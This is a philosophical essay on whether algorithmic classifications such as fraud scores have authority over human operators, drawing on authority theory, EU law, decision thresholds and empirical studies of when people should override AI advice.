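The CDC's prominence could also give people reasons that didn't depend on whether its advice was right. Because so many people listened to it, its advice affected how many other passengers on a bus wore masks, and so how risky the journey was. A shopkeeper who required customers to follow the advice gave them another reason to follow it, which came from his right to decide who could enter his shop.

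The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has both expert staff and legal power over banks. It can require a large bank to hold more capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. Its economists' estimate of how much the bank could lose in a recession is evidence, and the bank's managers should take it seriously for the same reason they would listen to any good economist.

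The requirement itself comes from the office. Suppose the Federal Reserve sets it at 11 per cent. Economics may show that 5 per cent is too little and 20 per cent is more than the bank needs, but it is unlikely to show that 11 is right and 10.5 is wrong. Someone has to choose a figure so that banks, depositors and inspectors know what is required. Raz thought expertise had to be combined with this kind of line-drawing. Brennan mentions that not just anyone can run the Federal Reserve, and Viehoff's argument about offices explains why that matters. The figure will affect the public whoever chooses it, so it is better for a competent person to choose, even if most people couldn't identify who is competent.

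Suppose the bank's own economists know its loans better than the Federal Reserve does, and they are right that 10 per cent would be safe. The Federal Reserve still has good reason to insist on 11 per cent, because many banks that think they are safe are wrong. Hurd would say that the order alone gives the bank no reason to comply, but that the bank should consider the people who rely on banks to follow the rules. Raz would ask whether the bank's managers could be trusted to use their better knowledge honestly, as he asks of his car expert.

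## What kind of authority can an algorithm's classification have over an operator?

A bank's managers who think the Federal Reserve's figure is too high can ask its economists how they arrived at it, but people who act on a computer's output often have nobody to ask. Suppose a benefits officer decides each morning which payments go out. Software classifies every claim by comparing it with past ones and assigning it to a category. The officer is the operator, the person who has to decide what to do about the claim.

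An operator opens the file of a man who gets help with his rent. Her screen shows, in turn, a risk score of 72 out of 100, the label "likely fraud", the recommendation "stop payment", and a notice from management ordering staff to stop every payment labelled "likely fraud".

### Four messages on a screen

Suppose investigators have looked into many earlier claims with scores near 72, and 72 per cent of those claims were fraudulent. The score then gives the officer a reason to believe that the man may be cheating. If he is, the fraud gives her a reason to stop paying him, and that reason would exist even if the software had missed the fraud.

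The software attaches the label to any claim that scores 70 or more. Because the officer has already seen the score, she learns nothing more about the man from the label. If she had seen only the label, she would know less, since claims that score 71 and 99 carry the same one. Somebody also had to choose the threshold of 70, perhaps to suit the number of investigators. If the office hired more investigators and lowered the threshold to 60, the software would label many more people "likely fraud" even though nothing about their claims had changed.

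Whether she should stop the payment depends on how bad each mistake would be. If stopping an honest man's rent is twice as bad as paying a dishonest one, she should stop it only when the chance of fraud is above two thirds, so a 72 per cent chance is enough. If it is four times as bad, the chance has to be above 80 per cent, and she should pay. The recommendation therefore depends on a view about how to weigh hardship against public money, which perhaps nobody has written down. On Hurd's account, the recommendation is evidence of what the officer ought to do, and poor evidence if whoever set the threshold cared too little about hardship. Kearns and Star would also call it a reason to stop the payment, though she shouldn't count it in full on top of the score it came from.

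Suppose the officer remembers that a colleague once mixed up this man's file with that of someone with the same name. The score, the label and the recommendation then lose nearly all their force, because they came from the wrong man's records. But the order in management's notice still covers the payment, and management may want her to stop it first and report the mix-up afterwards. Management claims to give her what Raz calls a protected reason. She might doubt that sensible managers meant the order to cover known mix-ups, but she can't settle that by looking at the score, because it depends on what they ordered.

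### Authority without beliefs

If the first three messages are evidence, the software might be an epistemic authority on fraud. The usual objection is that such an authority must know or understand more than the hearer does, but knowing requires believing, and software has no beliefs.

The philosopher Rico Hauswald considered this objection as it applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Hauswald saw three possible responses: deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs after all, or change the definition of an authority. He chose the third. On his functional account, a user defers to a system when she treats its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to settle what she believes. Her deference is justified if the outputs are reliably connected with the truth.

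Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees that some systems are "artificial epistemic authorities". He rejects accounts that require an authority to have beliefs, partly because he finds it very plausible that people already use AI systems as authorities. This inference is a little hasty, since people also rely on clocks without regarding them as authorities. The definition he borrows from Jäger is also difficult to apply, because it requires an authority to be "able, and prepared" to help, and software is prepared only in the sense that it is switched on.

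Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's account counts too many things as authorities. Tree rings are a very reliable sign of a tree's age, so on this account they would be an authority on it. Bell thinks this reduces authority to mere reliability. Hauswald could accept that tree rings are an authority and say that reliability is what matters, but then it is hard to see what calling the software an authority adds to calling it accurate.

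Hurd's theory allows a source without a mind to have authority. Her 1991 definition requires someone to state that the hearer ought to do something, which tree rings can't do. But the theoretical authority she attributed to legal texts in 1999, unlike advisory authority, doesn't depend on what anyone believed. If officers who consult the software treat claimants rightly more often than they otherwise could, the software has something very like the authority of those texts.

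Mizrahi gives two arguments against treating language models as authorities. The first is that they are "bullshit machines", where bullshit, in philosophy, usually means speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This worry is weaker for a fraud score, which the office can compare with what its investigators find. The second is that a model can't take responsibility for its outputs or be held to account for them. Koskinen makes a related point in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* about scientists, who depend on one another through trust. On the view she discusses, such trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable, so AI applications are not suitable objects of trust.

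Accountability also helps a layperson choose an adviser. Hurd thought she could recognise a good one partly by the adviser's motives, and someone who will lose her licence for carelessness has a motive to be careful. The officer can't judge software by its motives, but she can ask what its makers trained it to do. Cyr's *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* raises this question about the tools governments use. Software trained to recover as much money as possible may do that very well while stopping many honest people's rent payments.

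Cyr also warns about predictions from missing data, and contrasts families who use public programmes with families who have private insurance. The first group leaves records in government files that the second may not. A system that learns from those files could treat the first group as riskier simply because it has more information about them.

Bell would leave the definition of authority unchanged. He proposes that philosophers treat an AI system as if it were a human witness, unless they can see that a difference between the two matters to the question. The benefits office, for instance, can choose between two programs by comparing their track records and looking for signs of bias, as it would with two human experts. The choice doesn't depend on whether either program believes anything. The method works less well for blame, because a program, unlike a careless adviser who is dismissed,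 loses nothing when the office replaces it.

### An adviser or a thermometer?

The officer might treat the score as a reading from an instrument. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, examines this comparison for deep learning, in which a computer learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. People relied on mercury thermometers long before they could explain why mercury expands. Duede thinks they were justified, because a physical process connects the reading with the temperature. A program calculates a fraud score from whatever is in a man's file, including another man's records, and no similar process connects the score with his honesty.

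Other instruments do work by calculation, such as a computer simulation of the planets, which scientists trust because they know the equations behind it and when those equations apply. They can inspect every step of a deep learning model's arithmetic without learning what general principles it follows, if any. Duede doesn't think the model is like an expert either, since experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they say. He concludes that relying on deep learning must have a justification that philosophers haven't described before.

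Duede also denies that a good record in tests is enough. Models that do equally well on test data can perform differently in use, and unusual cases may be more common than the tests suggest. If a large factory closed, the benefits office might suddenly receive thousands of claims from people with work histories that the software had rarely met. Ferreira, however, thinks in *Inscrutable processes* that people can judge an inscrutable process only by whether it achieves what they want from it. The two positions are closer than they look if the office keeps checking results after it installs the software. It could investigate a random sample of claims each month, both labelled and unlabelled, and would notice when the score stopped working. But some people would already have lost their rent money by then, and Duede wants to know in advance whether the score will work.

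Duede's argument is about deep learning in science, but many risk scores are simpler. If the software adds 10 points for an undeclared address and 15 for a missing payslip, an auditor can read the formula and object to it.

In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori argue that AI may be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". The officer's screen supports this view. The score is much like an instrument's reading, and in Hurd's terms it is closer to a sign, such as a storm cloud, than to a signal that someone sends. But a person chose the words "likely fraud" to convey a judgment, and "stop payment" has the form of advice.

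The algorithm gives advice but can't answer questions about it. The claimant will want to know why his rent has stopped, and the officer will be like Lackey's oncologist, who knew her patient's diagnosis but couldn't explain it. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems lack the understanding that expertise requires, but that a person and a system together can be an authority. An officer who can read the file and explain the decision might supply the missing understanding. If she only passes on the label, the claimant is no better off than if he had dealt with the software directly.

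Lange also notes that artificial systems, unlike human advisers, show no hesitation or self-doubt. Because they usually do well, people may assume that a system has already taken their own information into account. The resident of the damaged flats could ask the engineer about the dust, but the officer has to find out some other way whether the software had any data about the mixed-up files. If it didn't, she should give her memory of the mix-up nearly full weight.

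### Can software give orders?

Suppose the makers replaced the recommendation with "You must stop this payment now". Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, would say that nobody had given the officer an order. For Himma, an authoritative directive must, among other things, be backed by the threat of a sanction and come from a personal and rational being who claims a right to issue it and has the power to impose its will. The software claims no right and has no will to impose, even if it displays the words of an order.

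Himma describes his method as explaining how people use the word "authority", so his account would have to change if that usage changed. Hurd's and Darwall's accounts provide better reasons to deny that software has authority. Today's fraud software almost certainly has none of the intentions that Hurd thought an order requires. It also lacks the standing that Darwall required, since an officer who ignored it would owe it no explanation or apology. Star and Delmas could still say that it had practical authority, but only in the broad sense in which an alarm clock might have it.

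Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, seems to disagree with Himma. He calls computer systems "automatic authorities" when they are used to exercise power over people by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options are. Usually the people who run the system hold the power. But Lazar thinks a system very likely exercises power itself if it can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not under anyone's effective control. He gives chatbots as a fairly clear example.

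By this test, the benefits managers have the power over the man's rent if they can move the threshold whenever they like. But if the software kept revising its own methods and stopped thousands of payments a night, faster than anyone could review them, Lazar would be inclined to say that the software had power over the man.

Power still doesn't give anyone a right to be obeyed, as the thief with a gun shows, and Lazar accepts this in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He argues that governments and companies increasingly use computer systems to govern, by which he means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution. Those who govern this way need legitimate procedures and proper authority, and reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out that they have both. So the powerful owe people explanations of how they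 decide. An office must already have its authority when it installs software, and secret or incomprehensible software makes that authority harder to show. Himma could agree with nearly all of this, since he describes who can issue a binding order, while Lazar describes who can change people's lives.

The power in these examples is over the claimant. Software can have power over the officer too, most simply by locking the payment button. She then has nothing to decide, so the question of whether to obey doesn't arise.

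### Where the duty comes from

A driver at a red light is also responding to a machine, but few people would say that the light has authority over him. If he has a duty to stop, it is because a legislature told drivers to stop at red lights. In Enoch's terms, the change of colour triggers the duty without being its source. The label "likely fraud" similarly triggers a duty for the officer, because management has ordered her to stop labelled payments and the label makes that order apply to this man's payment.

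Small changes to the example show that the evidence and the duty are separate. If an adviser at a housing charity could see the same label, he would have as much reason as the officer to suspect fraud, but no duty to act on it. If management withdrew the order on Friday, an identical label on Monday would be just as good evidence, but nobody would have a duty to follow it. And if management ordered staff to hold every hundredth payment for a random audit, the officer could have a duty to hold a payment she had no reason to suspect.

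The managers' order binds the officer only if they have the legal power to suspend payments in this way. On Raz's view, she must also do better by following them than by deciding each case herself. The software's accuracy helps determine whether the order is a good one. Managers could also have good reason to give an order that some officers would be right to break, as Alexander argued about laws.

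Cyr applies Raz's theory to software that supports government decisions, and lists several ways such software can fail to reflect the reasons that already apply to people. Programmers may code the wrong rule, the system may learn from biased records, or it may rely on a correlation that has nothing to do with the case. Suppose people who move house often are more likely to commit fraud. The man on the officer's screen has moved three times because his landlords sold their properties. That is no reason to stop his rent support, but it might account for much of his score. Managers who order staff to follow the label have replaced the staff's judgment with a process that may not reflect the right reasons.

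Cyr also sees a conflict with preemption. Someone who treats a directive as authoritative isn't supposed to check the reasons behind it, but fairness to the claimant may require that check. The conflict is less serious if the officer stops the payment as ordered and a separate appeals panel reviews the case, provided the panel can find out why the man scored 72. Cyr adds that for some decisions, being right matters less than being made by a responsible person who takes them seriously. Raz's independence condition allows for something like this, but it is about a person's own choices, and a man who needs the payment for his rent would probably prefer a correct decision.

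Ferreira is more relaxed about people who follow guidance without knowing the reasons for it. He calls this "mere conformity" and compares it to a child who keeps away from the stove because his parents told him to. The child avoids a burn even if he doesn't know that stoves are hot. Societies divide deliberation as they divide other work, and each person can achieve more by relying on others' conclusions. This is a good defence of an officer who can't follow the software's calculations. But Ferreira assumes that the process achieves its ends and that the ends are worthwhile. For the defence to hold, somebody in the benefits office has to know as much about the software as the parents know about stoves.

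### When the screen is all there is

Even without an order, an officer may feel unable to disagree. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven calls the improvement of human reasoning by computers "epistemic empowerment". He calls the opposite condition epistemic enslavement. It affects a user who depends on an expert system for what she knows and works in a narrow "epistemic niche", where she has no other source of information.

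Suppose the officer has 90 seconds for each case and can't open the file or telephone the claimant. If she pays a man whose claim carries the label, and he turns out to be a fraud, she can't point to anything that justified her decision. Van den Hoven concludes that operators in this position can't justify dissent. According to *How to be a responsible slave* (2009), which rejects his argument, he holds that they are not morally responsible for the accidents they cause. He tries to preserve some of their responsibility by arguing that people have earlier "meta-task responsibilities" to make sure they can do their work without causing harm. The officer might have had a duty to object when management took away the files.

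Van den Hoven is right about what the operator should believe. With no evidence of her own, she has no grounds for putting the chance of fraud at anything but 72 per cent. But she can accept that score and still argue for paying, on the grounds that 72 per cent is too low to justify the risk of stopping an honest man's rent. His argument is strongest when the screen shows only "stop payment", because she then can't tell how sure to be or how hardship was weighed. The managers decide whether she sees the score or only the instruction, so they bear much of the responsibility for her position.

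Some people comply even when they have other information. *Computer Says No* (Weggemans, 2025), a dissertation, takes its title from a *Little Britain* sketch in which a receptionist tells a patient that, according to the computer, he is already dead. Weggemans describes a Belgian woman who set out for Brussels, an hour away, but followed her navigation system to Zagreb, although the road signs changed from Dutch to French and then to German. A tourist in Amsterdam followed his phone's directions and cycled into a motorway tunnel, even though he had seen the red signs and remembered thinking that he wasn't allowed in.

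Researchers often attribute such behaviour to trust in technology. Weggemans thinks trust can't be the whole explanation, because some people felt unable to ignore a computer even when they distrusted its output or believed it was wrong. He calls the influence of such systems "digital authority". In the terms used for governments, this is de facto rather than legitimate authority.

An officer who is sure that the label is wrong but stops the payment anyway is a clearer example than the cyclist, who may simply have believed his phone over the signs. She may expect people to blame her if she pays and the man is a fraud, but to blame the computer if she follows the label. That gives her a reason to comply, perhaps a strong one, but it comes from how the office treats its staff. It isn't evidence of fraud, and it doesn't justify the decision to the man who has lost his rent.

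### Credit scores

European courts have had to decide when a score amounts to a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. The agency described its method in general terms but refused to say what weight it gave to each factor, and it argued that the bank had made the decision.

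EU data protection law forbids important decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court was worried that if only the bank had made a decision, a rejected applicant could get no explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, and would have no right to one from SCHUFA, the company that produced it.

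Officially, the score was only evidence about the borrower, and SCHUFA gave the banks no orders. The Court looked at how much difference the score made in practice, which is close to what Weggemans calls digital authority. This approach makes sense for protecting borrowers, but it can't show how a loan officer reasoned. An officer who weighs a very accurate score against everything else she knows may follow it almost every time, just as the resident who properly weighed the engineer's opinion sided with the engineer in every disagreement. The officer's refusals would then look the same as those of an officer who never read the file.

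The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the operator. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 14 was due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

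Under the Act, operators should therefore treat an output as something they may reject. The order to stop every labelled payment is hard to reconcile with this, since it would forbid staff to override the software even where the software allowed it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give the people who oversee those systems the necessary authority as well as training.

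### Military targets

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, but the law of war has its own rule about checking. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat him as one. These rules make no exception for targets that a computer has picked out.

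Suppose software classifies a truck in a satellite image as a rocket launcher, with 9 to 1 odds of being right. The classification is evidence that a commander may use to help verify the target. But if he could also send a drone to look at the truck, he hasn't done everything feasible by relying on the classification alone.

A second opinion helps only if it adds evidence. Suppose an analyst who is right 80 per cent of the time examines drone footage without knowing the software's output. If she also thinks the truck is a launcher, the odds that it is one rise from 9:1 to 36:1. If she doesn't, they fall to 2.25:1, which leaves a 31 per cent chance that the truck is something else. But if she looks at the same satellite image, already labelled "launcher", and simply agrees, the odds may still be 9:1, and two people will have approved the attack on one piece of evidence.

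What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A commander under fire may have a few seconds and no other source of information. He is then in van den Hoven's narrow niche, and acting on the classification may be all that the rule requires. An army that has time but chooses to generate targets faster than its analysts can examine them has a much weaker excuse.

A general can't order his staff to attack every truck that the software labels and thereby remove the duty to check them. He can take the decision away from his staff and make it himself, as benefits managers may be able to do with their officers. But the Protocol places the duty on whoever plans or decides on the attack, so he would then have to make sure that someone checks the trucks.

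## When should an operator follow a classification?

A commander who has time to send a drone should look at a truck before attacking it. The benefits officer can also investigate a claim further before she stops anyone's rent payments. How much she should investigate depends on how likely the claim is to be fraudulent and on what she could do about it.

Suppose her office buys new software that gives no scores and only flags suspicious claims. One claim in a hundred is fraudulent. The software flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. So only 90 of the 585 flagged claims, or 15.4 per cent, are fraudulent.

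Most of the claims the software flags are honest, even though it catches 90 per cent of frauds, because honest claimants are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. An officer who hears the 90 per cent figure might easily think that a flagged claim is 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent. The share of false flags grows as the thing an office is looking for becomes rarer. Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, raises the rarity of terrorist attacks as a problem for software meant to prevent them. If one traveller in 100,000 were a terrorist, software with the same error rates would flag about 5,600 travellers for every terrorist it caught.

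### From the flag to a decision

The flag is still good evidence, since it raises the chance of fraud from 1 per cent to 15.4 per cent. To decide whether that is enough, the officer has to compare what she would gain by acting rightly with what she would lose by acting wrongly. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is fraudulent, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *H* the harm of acting if it isn't, both compared with leaving the claim alone. She should act only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

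*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

which is the same as

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

She could start an inquiry by asking the claimant for a bank statement. This would be a small nuisance to an honest person and might uncover a fraud that would otherwise go on for years, so suppose *H* is 1 and *B* is 20. The inquiry is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The chance is well above that for a flagged claim but only about 0.1 per cent for an unflagged one, because 10 of the 9,415 unflagged claims are fraudulent.

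She could also stop the payment at once. An honest tenant might lose his home, while stopping a dishonest one now rather than after an inquiry saves only a few weeks' money. Suppose *H* is 4 and *B* is 1. (Only the ratio matters, so the units needn't be the same as for the inquiry.) The chance of fraud would then have to be above 80 per cent, but it is only 15.4 per cent. If she stopped all 585 flagged payments, she would cut off 495 honest people to catch 90 dishonest ones.

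So the same flag can justify sending a letter but not stopping someone's rent payment. A recommendation to stop the payment already includes values for *H* and *B*. Robbins argues that machines whose reasoning is opaque should not make value judgments about what people ought to do. A benefits office could follow this principle by using the software only to estimate the chance of fraud and having managers publish the threshold for each action. The estimate would be no easier to understand, but claimants could ask the managers to defend the thresholds.

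### Adding an observation

The officer first checks the claimant's address against the council's records. Suppose the addresses do not match for 80 per cent of fraudulent claimants and 10 per cent of honest ones, and that these figures also hold among flagged claims. Of the 90 flagged frauds, 72 will have a mismatch, and so will about 50 of the 495 honest claims. A flagged claim with a mismatch is therefore 59 per cent likely to be fraudulent. That is a strong reason to inquire, but still not enough to stop the payment. A second, independent sign of equal strength would raise the chance to 92 per cent, and she could then stop the payment.

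If the addresses match, the chance of fraud falls to 3.9 per cent. This is below the threshold even for an inquiry, so she should ignore the flag and pay the claim.

The calculation is correct only if the figures hold among flagged claims. Suppose the software had already compared the addresses and flagged many honest people because theirs didn't match. Mismatches might then turn up in 85 per cent of the flagged frauds and 80 per cent of the flagged honest claims. Finding a mismatch would raise the chance of fraud only from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent, but an officer who thought it was new information would put the chance at 59 per cent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that this kind of mistake can make a person's decisions worse with AI advice than without it, although extra information never harms someone who combines it correctly.

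### When overriding helps

Operators often form an opinion of the case and then follow or override the software without calculating anything. When an operator and the software disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If an officer overrides the software 100 times and is right in 60 of those cases, she corrects 60 mistakes and introduces 40. If she is right in only 40, following the software would have led to fewer mistakes. So, if all mistakes are equally bad, overriding helps only if she is right in more than half of the cases she overrides.

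An operator's general accuracy doesn't matter to whether she should override the software. A new recruit who knows little about fraud can improve on excellent software if she overrides it only when she knows that someone has mixed up the files. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man's trips to the cinema very well until he breaks his leg.

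Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never abandons an answer on which they agree. Then the two together will be more accurate than either alone if and only if most of the person's overrides are right. They also examined seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often doctors were right when they kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's.

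| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart rhythms (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Risk of bleeding (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Bowel lesions (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
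| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

In three of the seven studies, doctors with AI did better than both doctors alone and AI alone. Those were also the three studies where most of the overrides were right, and where the doctors on their own were slightly more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap", and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. Another, simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes for doctors to find, so they have to be more selective about when to disagree. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, including all four where the doctors made things worse, so real systems may not produce the same pattern.

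Counting right and wrong overrides can also mislead when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the officer refuses to stop 100 payments that the software recommended stopping, and 70 of the claimants turn out to be frauds. The software was right about fraud more than twice as often as she was. But if stopping an honest claimant's rent is four times as bad as paying a dishonest claimant's, her overrides prevented 120 units of harm and caused 70. A manager who counted only the honest claimants would wrongly tell her to stop overriding the software.

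### Do people override the right cases?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

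In one of these experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

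Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how people combine an AI's prediction with what they already know. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients with the AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither, and compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved towards them but on average became no more accurate. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, did improve their accuracy.

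Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The radiologists improved when the AI confidently predicted that a disease was absent and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues think the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion and treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The second mistake is the one the officer made about the addresses. Because of these mistakes, giving a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone would usually have been better than giving it to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction.

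More capable AI hasn't removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In 420 papers, nearly all new, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The experiments differ too much for these averages to predict the result in a particular office. But AI outperforms people in more and more tasks, and in the earlier review, adding a person made results worse in such tasks.

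Doctors have had similar difficulties. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a large language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes another trial, in which the model improved doctors' decisions about how to treat patients, but the doctors using it still did no better than the model alone.

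Deciding when to follow advice is difficult partly because the same habits affect both how people resist bad advice and how they accept good advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51 to 34 per cent among non-experts in an art task, and from 51 to 44 per cent among professionals in a dermatology task. When the professionals were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about 85 per cent of the time, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed it only about 10 per cent of the time. In the art task, the people who best resisted misleading advice also tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

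Experience makes operators less likely to follow a wrong classification, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

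An operator might do better if the screen showed when to be suspicious, but people don't always use such signs well. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Some participants saw both assessments and the overall advice. They followed the advice more often when the two assessments agreed, but disagreement made no difference. The researchers had made the advice right 75 per cent of the time either way, so agreement was no reason for extra trust. The participants could hardly have known that, and in many real systems agreement probably is a good sign. It is more worrying that they ignored the disagreements. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less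 likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

Combining human and machine judgement sometimes improves results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's help did about 10 per cent better than the better of the two working alone. But a stock order is a quantity, so a person can improve a recommendation by adjusting it slightly, whereas an operator can only accept or reject a yes-or-no classification.

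*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task much closer to the benefits officer's. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court may rule against him by default, but it is supposed to check the creditor's papers first. In Los Angeles, staff have about four minutes for each case. The researchers built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and quotes the passages its recommendation relies on. In an experiment, 66 law students were 6 per cent more accurate and 26 per cent faster with the assistant. They had more time than court staff do, so the experiment can't show how carefully a hurried clerk would read the quotations.

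### Overrides outside the laboratory

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. Weggemans reports that if the judges had followed the tool, they would have released 90 per cent of defendants without asking for money. They released defendants on those terms in less than a third of cases, and after a few years they were releasing fewer people than before the law. They were also more likely to override the tool's recommendation in favour of harsher conditions when the defendant was black than when a similar defendant was white. A right to override can therefore bring back the prejudices that a score was meant to prevent. But some judges may use the right well. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges in which a minority did better than the algorithm, perhaps because they were better than other judges at identifying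 what mattered in information the algorithm didn't have.

Ordinary records make it hard to tell which overrides were right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined follow-up scans of patients whose radiologists had rejected an AI's finding of a blood clot in the lung. In 65 per cent of these scans, the radiologist and the AI now agreed that there was no clot, and in 31 per cent they agreed that there was one. This suggests that most of the rejections were correct, but a clot can form or dissolve between scans, and doctors don't choose patients for a second scan at random.

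If a benefits office investigates only the claims its officers stop, it will never find out how many of the claims they paid against the software's advice were fraudulent. To learn whether overrides help, it would have to investigate a random sample of them.

### Lange's rule

If people override so badly, perhaps they should simply accept a more accurate system's output. Lange calls this "AI Preemptionism", the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons for belief. The usual argument for it is the track-record argument, which he grants is especially attractive for systems that don't get tired or have career interests.

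He rejects the view because he thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI. A user assumes that the system has already considered whatever she knows, and she may have little independent information to check it against if algorithms also choose much of what she reads. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an AI's unexplained diagnosis has no reasons to put in its place, whereas a human colleague could usually have given her some.

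Lange therefore treats an AI's output as one reason to be combined with the user's others. In practice, he proposes that the user withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A person or another system of comparable reliability disagrees.
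- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

An operator defers unless she has grounds to hesitate. The benefits officer would have grounds if the claimant were a fisherman paid by a share of the catch and the software had been tested only on wage earners. She would also have them if audits showed that the software often flagged honest people who had moved house, if an investigator who had visited the claimant thought he was honest, or if she remembered the mixed-up files.

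Lange's rule is closer to preemption than Lange suggests. Constantin and Grundmann accept a similar limit, on which an authority's word defeats only evidence that the authority has taken into account. They too could therefore let the officer use her memory of the mixed-up files. If she has only an uneasy feeling from reading the same file that the software processed, Lange's rule and preemption with this limit would both require her to accept the classification, and it is hard to see what her own reasons still contribute. Lange's rule differs more from the stricter view that Grundmann defended in 2021, on which laypeople may consider disagreement among experts but not their own reasons about the expert's subject, even if those reasons are new.

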